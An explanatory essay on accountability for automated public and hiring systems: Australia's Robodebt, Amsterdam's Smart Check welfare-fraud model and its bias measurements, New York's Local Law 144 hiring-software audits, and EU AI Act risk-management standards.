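The New Daily (2023) reported that the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Mortgage Business reported A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts affecting more than 400,000 people, a larger sum because it includes all debts raised, not only the money collected. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gave a figure of more than 500,000 victims. The government cancelled the averaged debts, repaid what it had collected and agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

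Holmes condemned the "dishonesty and collusion" behind the scheme, as quoted in InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023), and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In June 2024 the commission declined to investigate because it thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*. The Conversation's *In failing to probe Robodebt, Australia’s anti-corruption body fell* reports that the commission's inspector then found its commissioner had committed "officer misconduct" by failing to remove himself fully from the decision.

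The National Anti-Corruption Commission eventually investigated and published its findings in March 2026, eleven years after the Cabinet committee's approval. It found serious corrupt conduct by two officials. Mark Withnell of DHS had intentionally misled DSS officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson of DSS had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison. It referred nobody to prosecutors, because key admissions in its investigation could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak. The Independent Australia opinion article *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticised the commission for holding its hearings in private.

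### Why the software would have passed its tests

Suppose a tester in 2015 had the casual worker's record and the scheme's specification, which required dividing yearly income by 26, applying the benefit formula and subtracting the result from what the worker had received. The expected answer would be a debt of $5,525, and the software would pass the test because it produces that figure.

This is verification in Kroll and colleagues' sense, and a good engineer would also have validated the scheme. They could have taken 500 past recipients, compared their calculated debts with their payslips and counted the false debts. That would have exposed the inaccuracy before DHS sent any letters. Technical assurance could therefore have covered much more than the arithmetic, though someone at DHS would have had to ask for the study and act on it.

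Even so, a count of false debts wouldn't have settled the legal question, which depended on what the Social Security Act required. If Parliament had changed the Act to base future benefits on average income, DHS could have lawfully used the same calculation and code. Parliament might have had good reasons to refuse, since a benefit based on the current fortnight's income helps people when they have no money, even if they will earn well later in the year.

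Many of the recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme therefore concern the information available to decision-makers and outsiders. It recommended that budget proposals say whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on the point, and that heads of departments have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. It also recommended publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them. An expert who had seen the averaging rule could have worked out the casual worker's false debt on paper.

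The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the changes to the budget process and to dealings with the Ombudsman have since been made. The Royal Commission also asked the government to consider a body to audit automated decisions for technical quality and fairness. IDM reported that the government had not set one up by June 2024.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began developing its Smart Check model in 2019, the year a Dutch childcare benefits scandal came to light. The national government had used an algorithm to create fraud risk profiles, and nearly 35,000 parents had been falsely accused. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam's officials wanted to show that a city could use such a model fairly. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw investigated the attempt, and the Pulitzer Center also published their main article, *Inside Amsterdam’s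 High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. The applicant may have to wait for money during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check, the city's fraud model, was supposed to take over the first screening, flag fewer people and find more applications with real errors. The city expected it to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

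The officials who built Smart Check had a reasonable case. The city argued in *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the national Algorithm Register, that Smart Check treated most groups more equally than caseworkers did and would lead to fewer needless investigations. The model could not refuse anyone a benefit, whereas the Robodebt software's calculation could become a demand for money. If Smart Check flagged an application, one employee checked the flag, a second investigated and a third made the decision.

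Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of machine-learning model whose predictions are easier to understand than most. It used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, and it flagged anyone whose risk score exceeded 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided inputs such as postcodes that might stand in for ethnicity. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so if investigators had been harsher on one group, the model could learn to be harsher on that group too.

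### Four ways to measure bias

Leaving nationality out did not make the model neutral, since the other inputs could still correlate with it. The city therefore measured how the model treated different groups, as New York City requires employers to do for hiring software. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an account of the journalists' methods, gives these figures for the first version:

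| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | flagged people ÷ everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged people ÷ everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged people ÷ flagged people | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged people ÷ people whose applications needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

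Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of the measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the false discovery rate, because flags against them were more often mistaken. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. It thought the false discovery rate reflected the model's efficiency more than harm to vulnerable groups.

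This choice had consequences for the other measures, because three of them are linked:

false positive share = share flagged × false discovery rate

The model flagged 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants, and 33.33% of those flags were wrong, so its false positive share for that group was 17.68%. If the city had brought this share to 15% in both groups while flagging each group as often as before, the false discovery rate (the share of flags that were wrong) would have been 43% for Dutch applicants and 28% for others. The gap in that rate would have grown from about 6 percentage points to 15. Also flagging both groups equally often would have closed the gaps in both measures. But if applications that needed investigation were more common in one group, the model would then have missed more of them in that group.

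By Amsterdam's chosen measure, the first version of its model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city ran the same comparison on its caseworkers and found that they were biased against women and Dutch nationals.

The city then reweighted the training data to correct the model. Among past applicants who had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. Among applicants who had not deserved investigation, it did the opposite. This weakened the link the model had learned between signs of a non-Western background and suspicion. Afterwards, the false positive shares were almost equal, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal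 tests. However, the gap in false discovery rates grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

### The objections of welfare recipients

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and their advocates, had first heard about Smart Check in autumn 2021. In March 2022 it had already advised the city to abandon the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The council wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone's data through an algorithm was disproportionate. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, the council also objected to using age as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control.

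The city removed age and some other inputs but continued the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefit system. That is a weak answer to the point about 3%, which is an argument about proportion and doesn't depend on anyone's feelings about welfare.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, doubted that reweighting could make the model fair. He argued that a model that treated migrants fairly on average might still be unfair to migrant women, and that if the city corrected this, the model might still be unfair to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. The elected city council had little chance to discuss any of this. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said that councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of development, and that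 the city was informing them rather than asking them to vote.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

The city tested the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. According to the journalists, it flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were no more likely to be right. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

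Lighthouse Reports suggests that the model flagged extra people because its threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for real applicants. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Engineers could have raised the threshold, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

The city's more favorable account, on openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The performance claim is doubtful because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. However, the main article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model.

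It may be fair to call the bias "inconclusive". If equal numbers of men and women applied and the model wrongly flagged 100 people, a 22% gap would mean about 55 women and 45 men, which could easily happen by chance. The journalists' figures also have limits. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned the totals, and it could not fully reproduce its earlier results. Still, the city answered the first records request immediately and gave outsiders far more to check than DSS gave Australia's Ombudsman.

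De Koning conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. His team wanted about 12 more months to improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that revealed enormous bias. The city council backed his decision in April 2024. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

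### What testing contributed

De Zwart argued that the city had applied the whole toolkit of responsible AI to "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". On this view, testing can improve a system but cannot determine whether the city should have it. Defenders of testing can reply that the project continued for 20 months after the Participation Council objected to Smart Check in 2022. Groot Wassink stopped the project after the pilot, citing the risk of discrimination. Without the tests, the city might also have deployed the first, more biased version.

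That reply is right that the tests moved the city, but there were also grounds to stop that did not come from testing. The council could make its argument about proportion before the pilot, because it did not depend on how well the model worked. In Australia, too, DSS had enough reason to oppose averaging before DHS used it to collect any money. Amsterdam's tests gave the alderman evidence that was harder to dismiss than an advisory body's objections.

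Groot Wassink had to decide for himself what to do with the results. De Koning's team saw the same figures and wanted to continue, but he stopped because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. No pilot of 1,600 applications could have met that condition. If he had asked only that the model be less biased than caseworkers, the team might have got its extra year. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have adopted Smart Check without settling whether it should profile applicants in this way. IJmker said that such questions belong to politics or ethics, "and that's something you cannot put into a checkbox".

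Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, raised the strongest objection to the decision to stop it. The city went back to having caseworkers screen applications, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. If bias justified stopping the model, it was also a reason to change how caseworkers screen. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but postponed it several times.

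Applicants also lost one of their channels for raising the matter in January 2024, when the city council abolished the Participation Council. According to the municipality's notice (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly. The notice promises a new arrangement and does not mention Smart Check. De Zwart has suggested that the city's data scientists work instead on an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied.

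## New York's bias audits of hiring software

Amsterdam chose to test its fraud model for bias, and an alderman stopped the pilot after seeing the results. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers in the city to have their hiring software tested for bias every year, but lets them keep using it whatever the test shows. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023.

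### What the law requires

An employer may use an automated tool to screen job applicants, or employees seeking promotion, only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor may not work for the employer or the software vendor, or have a financial stake in either. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

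The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar statistical techniques to score, rank, classify or recommend people. It does not cover programs that only follow rules written by a person, as Robodebt's did, or software that transcribes interviews. It also excludes software that searches a database of CVs and invites people to apply, because those people are not yet candidates.

The most important exclusion depends on how the employer uses the tool. Under DCWP's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. For example, a bank needs an audit if it ranks finalists by a formula that weights a software score at 40%, an interview at 30% and experience at 30%. If the bank changes the weights to 35%, 35% and 30%, it no longer needs an audit because the score doesn't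 outweigh the interview, even though the software has nearly as much influence as before.

### The impact ratio

The central figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the selection rates are 30% and 50%. The women's impact ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, and the men's is 1. The auditor calculates the ratio for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations such as Asian women.

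US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact on a group, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The women's 0.6 is well below that, but Local Law 144 requires the employer only to publish the figure. DCWP's guidance states that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results", so the employer need not replace the tool, adjust it or explain the gap. In the terms of a control loop, the law requires a measurement but sets no target, so there is no defined error for the employer to correct.

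Anti-discrimination law may require more than the audit law does. In December 2025 New York State amended its Human Rights Law to recognise expressly that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effect, whatever the employer intended. The National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that an employer whose tool has such an effect may have to show that the tool is related to the job and necessary for the business, and that a less discriminatory practice would not meet the same need. A published impact ratio of 0.6 could therefore help a rejected applicant, but only if she sues.

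The law otherwise relies on publicity. In the plan described by Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a job-seeker would notice that an employer used AI, look up the audit and see whether the software was likely to be biased against her. Employers would then choose less biased software to avoid losing applicants. This works only if job-seekers can find the notices and audits.

### How many employers published anything

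In the law's first months, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

These counts don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. If no audit report was found for an employer, it might not use hiring software, might have decided that its software fell outside the definition, or might have posted the report on an obscure page. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply but cannot tell which of the others are violating the law. The study also dates from about five months after enforcement began, when some employers may still have been looking for an auditor.

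A longer search found more audits, but still few. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though not all such software would need an audit.

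Of these 116 audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit can contain such a ratio even if the tool doesn't discriminate, because it reports many ratios and some of the groups are tiny. In DCWP's own example of an audit, only one of the 23 ratios is below 0.8. That ratio is 0.79, for Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. If the tool had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90.

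The published audits may also show better results than the unpublished ones. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year and point out that a discrimination case can cost an employer much more. An employer that expects a bad result therefore has a financial reason not to publish an audit, or not to commission one.

### What the audits miss

The law is weak partly because the impact ratio is a narrow measure. It covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability. Like the share flagged in Amsterdam's tests, it shows only how often the tool selects people from each group, not whether it picks the right people.

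If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor counts how many in each group scored above the median. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 50 of each score above it. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a third of men's. The impact ratio would still be 1, because the calculation ignores the employer's cut-off.

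Many applicants also don't state their race or sex, and the city does not let auditors infer it. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, this information was missing for some applicants. They calculated how far the gaps could change the results. For a group with *s* people selected out of *a* applicants, and *x* applicants whose group is unknown, the true selection rate lies between these limits:

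s ÷ (a + x) and (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

Suppose the tool selects 45 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, so the women's ratio is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not give their sex. If those 50 were all women and all rejected, the women's selection rate would be 45 ÷ 150 = 30% and their ratio 0.6. If they were all women and all selected, the rate would be 63% and the ratio 1.27. By this method, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants were spread across groups like the others, the figure fell to 28%, which still leaves a lot of uncertainty in ratios meant to guide job-seekers.

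Some audits reveal almost nothing about the employer that posts them. An auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer using a tool for the first time can rely entirely on other companies' data. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data, and 16% of the reports did so. DCWP sets no standard for test data beyond requiring the summary to explain where it came from. In some audits, the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random. Such an audit can satisfy the rule, but random scores contain no information about how the software treats anyone, so the audit gives the employer no reason to change a hiring decision.

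Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, trace part of the problem to the city's rules, which leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who sell these audits, describe their company's software for automating compliance in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They list the impact ratio and the reliability of the data among the matters that future laws should handle better.

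### Who decides whether the law applies

A better ratio would make no difference to an employer that never commissions an audit. In practice, each employer decides whether its software meets the definition, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging that decision. Two employers can use identical software and only one of them may need an audit, depending on how much weight each gives the software's score. Applicants and researchers cannot see that weight, and DCWP could find out only by asking the employer.

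The employer is also the only party with duties under the law. Most employers rent their hiring software, and the vendor that built it and knows it best does not have to audit it. Wright and colleagues explain that the city put the duties on employers because it can regulate those in New York but not software companies based elsewhere.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

DCWP mostly waited for complaints, and very few people made them. To complain, an applicant had to know that an employer had used a tool and suspect that the employer had skipped the audit or the notice. Applicants who received no notice had the best grounds for complaint but were the least likely to know that a tool had been used.

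In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline posing as people with complaints about hiring software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of these calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, which conducts bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

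DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how employers posted the results. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have supplied expertise. All 32 companies had published something, so the comparison shows how well DCWP reviews published audits but does not cover employers that published none.

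The Comptroller concluded that DCWP could investigate on its own initiative but rarely did. Wright and colleagues had written in 2024 that the law gave DCWP no such power, but the law's text favours the Comptroller's reading, since it lets the city go to court over violations and does not require a complaint first. Relying on complaints was therefore largely DCWP's choice, which it defended by citing limited resources.

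DCWP also told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is a poor defence, because an agency that waits for complaints and loses most of them would not see such evidence even if violations were common. DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to track complaints, monitor the annual deadline and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints.

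The city has since given DCWP more staff and a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to its clients, reports that in September 2026 Levine announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. In October DCWP proposed a rule to stop companies escaping liability under consumer-protection law by blaming their technology. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes Levine's AI strategy as enforcing existing laws. His largest case so far, a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash, concerned workers' pay, not hiring software. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

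### What better engineering could repair

Engineers could fix many of the measure's flaws. They could calculate the ratio at the employer's real cut-off, report the range of values it could take given the missing data, and build test data that resembles actual applicants. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend reporting results in a machine-readable format, with a version number for each tool, so that outsiders can tell whether a ratio changed because the software did. The City Council would still have to decide how low a ratio may fall before the employer has to act, and whether the audits should cover older and disabled applicants.

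Engineering can do less about employers deciding for themselves whether the law applies. Hiring software could log each score alongside the final decision, so that an auditor could measure how closely decisions followed the scores instead of trusting the employer's description. But someone would need a legal right to see the logs. The city could solve the problem more simply by requiring an audit of every tool that scores applicants, whatever weight the employer gives the score.

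Enforcement depends mainly on an agency's powers, its staff and its willingness to use them. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers submit their audits to a central public register. A simple program could then flag late audits, but it would not find employers that had never submitted one, so investigators would still have to contact those employers. The DoorDash settlement combines engineering with legal enforcement. It requires the company to set up a monitoring system, including a platform through which workers can send details of their trips directly to DCWP's analysts. DoorDash accepted this requirement as part of a settlement with an agency that could take it to court.

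### The case for starting small

A defender of the law can say that a narrow duty is better than an ambitious one that nobody knows how to meet. The ratio is based on long-standing federal guidelines, and anyone with the counts can recompute it. If the council had required hiring software to be "fair", it would have faced the same problem as Amsterdam, where improving one measure of fairness can worsen another. A strict limit of 0.8 would also have been unreliable for small groups, since a single applicant can push a small group's ratio across it.

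The law also created a market for auditors and made public information that employers had previously kept to themselves, including the audits that Gerchick and colleagues criticise. Some employers stopped using the tools altogether even without enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). It is unknown whether applicants benefited, because the law doesn't require audits of the human recruiters who took over, and people can be biased too, as Amsterdam's caseworkers were.

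Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, as the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains. This ban supplies the limit that Local Law 144 lacks, and New York's ratios are the sort of evidence that would help someone enforce such a ban. New Yorkers can now bring similar claims under the amended state law. That also makes disclosure riskier for employers, because anyone who wants to sue can use a published ratio of 0.6 as evidence. An employer can lawfully avoid publishing a ratio by reducing the weight it gives its software's score.

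The defence is convincing for the impact ratio, since a crude measure is a reasonable start when nobody has agreed on a better one. But it doesn't justify the definition, because the city could have applied the same measure to every employer that scores applicants with software without making the audits any harder to carry out.

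## Technical standards under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide certain AI systems to reduce the risks to an "acceptable" level, whereas New York City requires employers to measure bias in their hiring software but sets no limit on it. The Act doesn't explain how to measure the risks or how much risk is acceptable, and it relies on technical standards for most of the detail. Private organisations write these standards, and a company that follows them can often certify its own system.

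### How a legal duty becomes an engineering task

The Act's most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use. Annex III lists these uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device. Separate duties apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

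The company that develops a high-risk system, or sells it under its own name, is its provider. The provider must meet essential requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. These requirements are short and general. A system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but an engineer needs to know how to measure accuracy, on what data, and when it is good enough.

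Since 1985, EU product legislation has set essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained this division in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission starts by requesting standards from recognised standards organisations. For AI it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including some outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts. The national bodies comment and vote on each draft in a stage called the enquiry, and normally vote again on the final text.

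The Commission then checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows this harmonised standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities treat its system as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show what is wrong. Providers may use other methods, but they must then prove that these satisfy the Act.

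Before selling the system, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the requirements. For most Annex III uses, Article 43 lets the provider do this itself by reviewing its quality management and technical documents and signing a declaration. Providers of some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may do so only if they have fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise they must use a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out such checks.

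The law on a product sets the conformity procedure for any AI inside it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, confirms that such products don't automatically need an outside assessment. The manufacturer may still rely on harmonised standards instead if the product's law allows it. In these cases, a standard affects whether anyone outside the company examines the system before people use it.

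The provider also makes the first decision on whether its system is high-risk. An Annex III system can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, but the provider must register the system in an EU database and document its assessment, which national authorities can request. In New York, there is no public record when an employer decides that the audit law doesn't apply to its software.

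### Acceptable risk in Article 9

Article 9 requires providers to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and take measures against them. According to the legal text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 9*, the risk left from each hazard and the overall residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable". Providers must first reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for risks they cannot eliminate. They must also give the organisations that will use the system the information and, where appropriate, the training they need. The duty covers only risks that design or technical information can reasonably reduce, according to another paragraph of the article, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

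Suppose a company sells software that monitors students through their webcams during online exams and flags suspected cheating, which is an Annex III use. The company tests it on 10,000 honest students, 200 of whom have a condition that causes involuntary movements. The software wrongly flags 20 of those 200 students (10%) and 98 of the other 9,800 (1%).

The engineers retrain the software on more recordings of students with such conditions, but the rates don't improve. They therefore add a control that requires a member of the university's staff to watch the recording before any student loses an exam result. If the reviewers clear nine out of ten wrongly flagged students, the residual risk for honest students is 1% for those with such conditions (about 2 of the 200), 0.1% for the rest (about 10 of the 9,800) and 0.12% overall. The company also warns universities about the difference between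 the two groups.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, the standard meant to guide the next step, is still a draft of 71 pages. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Most of its vocabulary comes from product safety, but it adds interference with fundamental rights to the usual definition of harm. Such interference counts even if the person suffers no loss or never learns of it, as with covert surveillance. Under the draft, the company must identify hazards, estimate the risks, control them, test the system, compare the residual risk with acceptability criteria, and keep a file of all this.

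The company sets those criteria itself. The draft requires them to be objective but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It defines acceptable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society".

The company could apply either of two objective criteria to the same test results. If it decides that no more than 0.2% of honest students may wrongly lose their results, its software passes, because the rate is 0.12%. If it instead applies that limit to every group, the software fails, because the rate among students with involuntary movements is 1%.

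Engineers can measure the error rates, find out whether another design would lower them, and check how often the reviewers catch mistakes. They can also warn that 2 cases out of 200 is a small number to base a rate on. But they cannot establish by measurement whether the average or the worst-affected group should count, or how many missed cheats must be prevented to justify one lost exam result. A survey could, in a sense, show what society's values are, but most respondents would not have the condition, and they might accept the software.

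The standard treats setting the criteria as more than a technical matter and makes the provider's management responsible for the policy on how to set them. It counts people as vulnerable if a disability or their circumstances expose them to more risk, and it describes consulting affected people, or groups that represent them, as useful when a provider defines its criteria. The students' representatives could therefore argue for the 0.2% limit in every group, but the company would still decide.

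A national authority could demand the file and dispute the choice. But if the standard becomes harmonised in this form, a company that followed the prescribed process will have the presumption of conformity, and the authority would have to argue that the company misjudged society's values.

Leaving out acceptable levels of risk is reasonable, since no single level could suit both exam software and a system that helps to control a power grid. ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices and the source of one of the draft's definitions, also leaves acceptable levels to the manufacturer. But a patient who bears the risk of a pacemaker being faulty also stands to benefit from the device. With the exam software, the honest student bears the risk and the university gets most of the benefit, so it matters more who weighs the risk against the benefit.

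Fundamental rights are also harder to fit into a calculation of probability and severity than injuries are. The draft distinguishes qualified rights, which the law allows to be limited under certain conditions, from absolute rights, which nobody may limit. It is hard to see what residual interference with an absolute right a provider could call acceptable. In a dispute over a qualified right such as privacy, a court would normally decide whether the conditions were met, but here the provider makes the first judgement about its own product. The draft's annex on setting criteria for such interference is informative, so providers don't have to follow it.

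*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* connects acceptable residual risk with the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". On that reading, a rate below 0.2% would not be enough if the company could cheaply reduce it further, perhaps by having a second person review each recording. This would rule out the most lenient criteria the company could set, but someone would still have to decide how much it should spend to save one student's exam result.

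### The late standards and the new dates

The Commission first requested the AI standards in May 2023. The draft standard on risk management was due to reach the enquiry stage in February 2025 but reached it only in May 2026, according to its catalogue entry, which gives a forecast publication date of the end of March 2027. DIN, the German standards body, is inviting comments until 11 November 2026 on its edition of the draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), which costs at least €173.40.

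To save time, CEN and CENELEC announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a draft with a positive enquiry result would skip the final vote, and that JTC 21 would deal with any comments in the next version of the standard. They called the measure exceptional and temporary. The drawback was that a provider could rely on a standard whose known faults the committee had not yet corrected.

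The next draft to go to enquiry, on providers' quality management, did not qualify for the shortcut. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that too few national bodies voted in favour, and that those that did represented too small a share of the population. The enquiry produced 1,288 comments. The national bodies are evidently willing to turn down the committee's work, although the vote doesn't show whether they were concerned about people's rights or companies' costs.

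A later vote on the quality-management standard closed in June 2026. The catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows it as published on 4 August but not harmonised, so at that point it did not give providers the presumption of conformity. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and bias as still under development.

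Under the original Act, the duties for Annex III systems would have applied from 2 August 2026, before most of these standards existed. The EU postponed those duties through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, a summary by the law firm Garrigues, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original date for AI in regulated products was August 2027.

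The European Union's reasons for the amendment included the late standards and member states' delays in setting up their authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. Postponement is defensible because small companies in particular would otherwise have had to guess what the Act required and pay for advice on their guesses. But the people these systems assess must wait 16 months longer for the duties that protect them to apply. If the risk-management standard appears in March 2027, the Commission will have about eight months to assess it and publish the reference, and providers will need some of that time to apply it.

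### The objection to private standards bodies

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about how the standards are developed. It argued that a few large companies dominate the process, that the public cannot find out whom the experts represent, and that consultants on the committee should have to disclose their clients. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. In her letter to the Commission, published as *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she observed that CEN and CENELEC would have to make technical choices and also "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights.

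Standards bodies have little experience with choices about fundamental rights. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) point out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that before the AI Act, the EU had never used harmonised standards or the CE mark, the label on products that meet EU rules, to show compliance with fundamental rights. Engineers can set safe limits for electric current, but their training doesn't equip them to decide how closely a university may watch its students. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, insists in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* that standards remain technical tools and not regulate workers' rights or working conditions.

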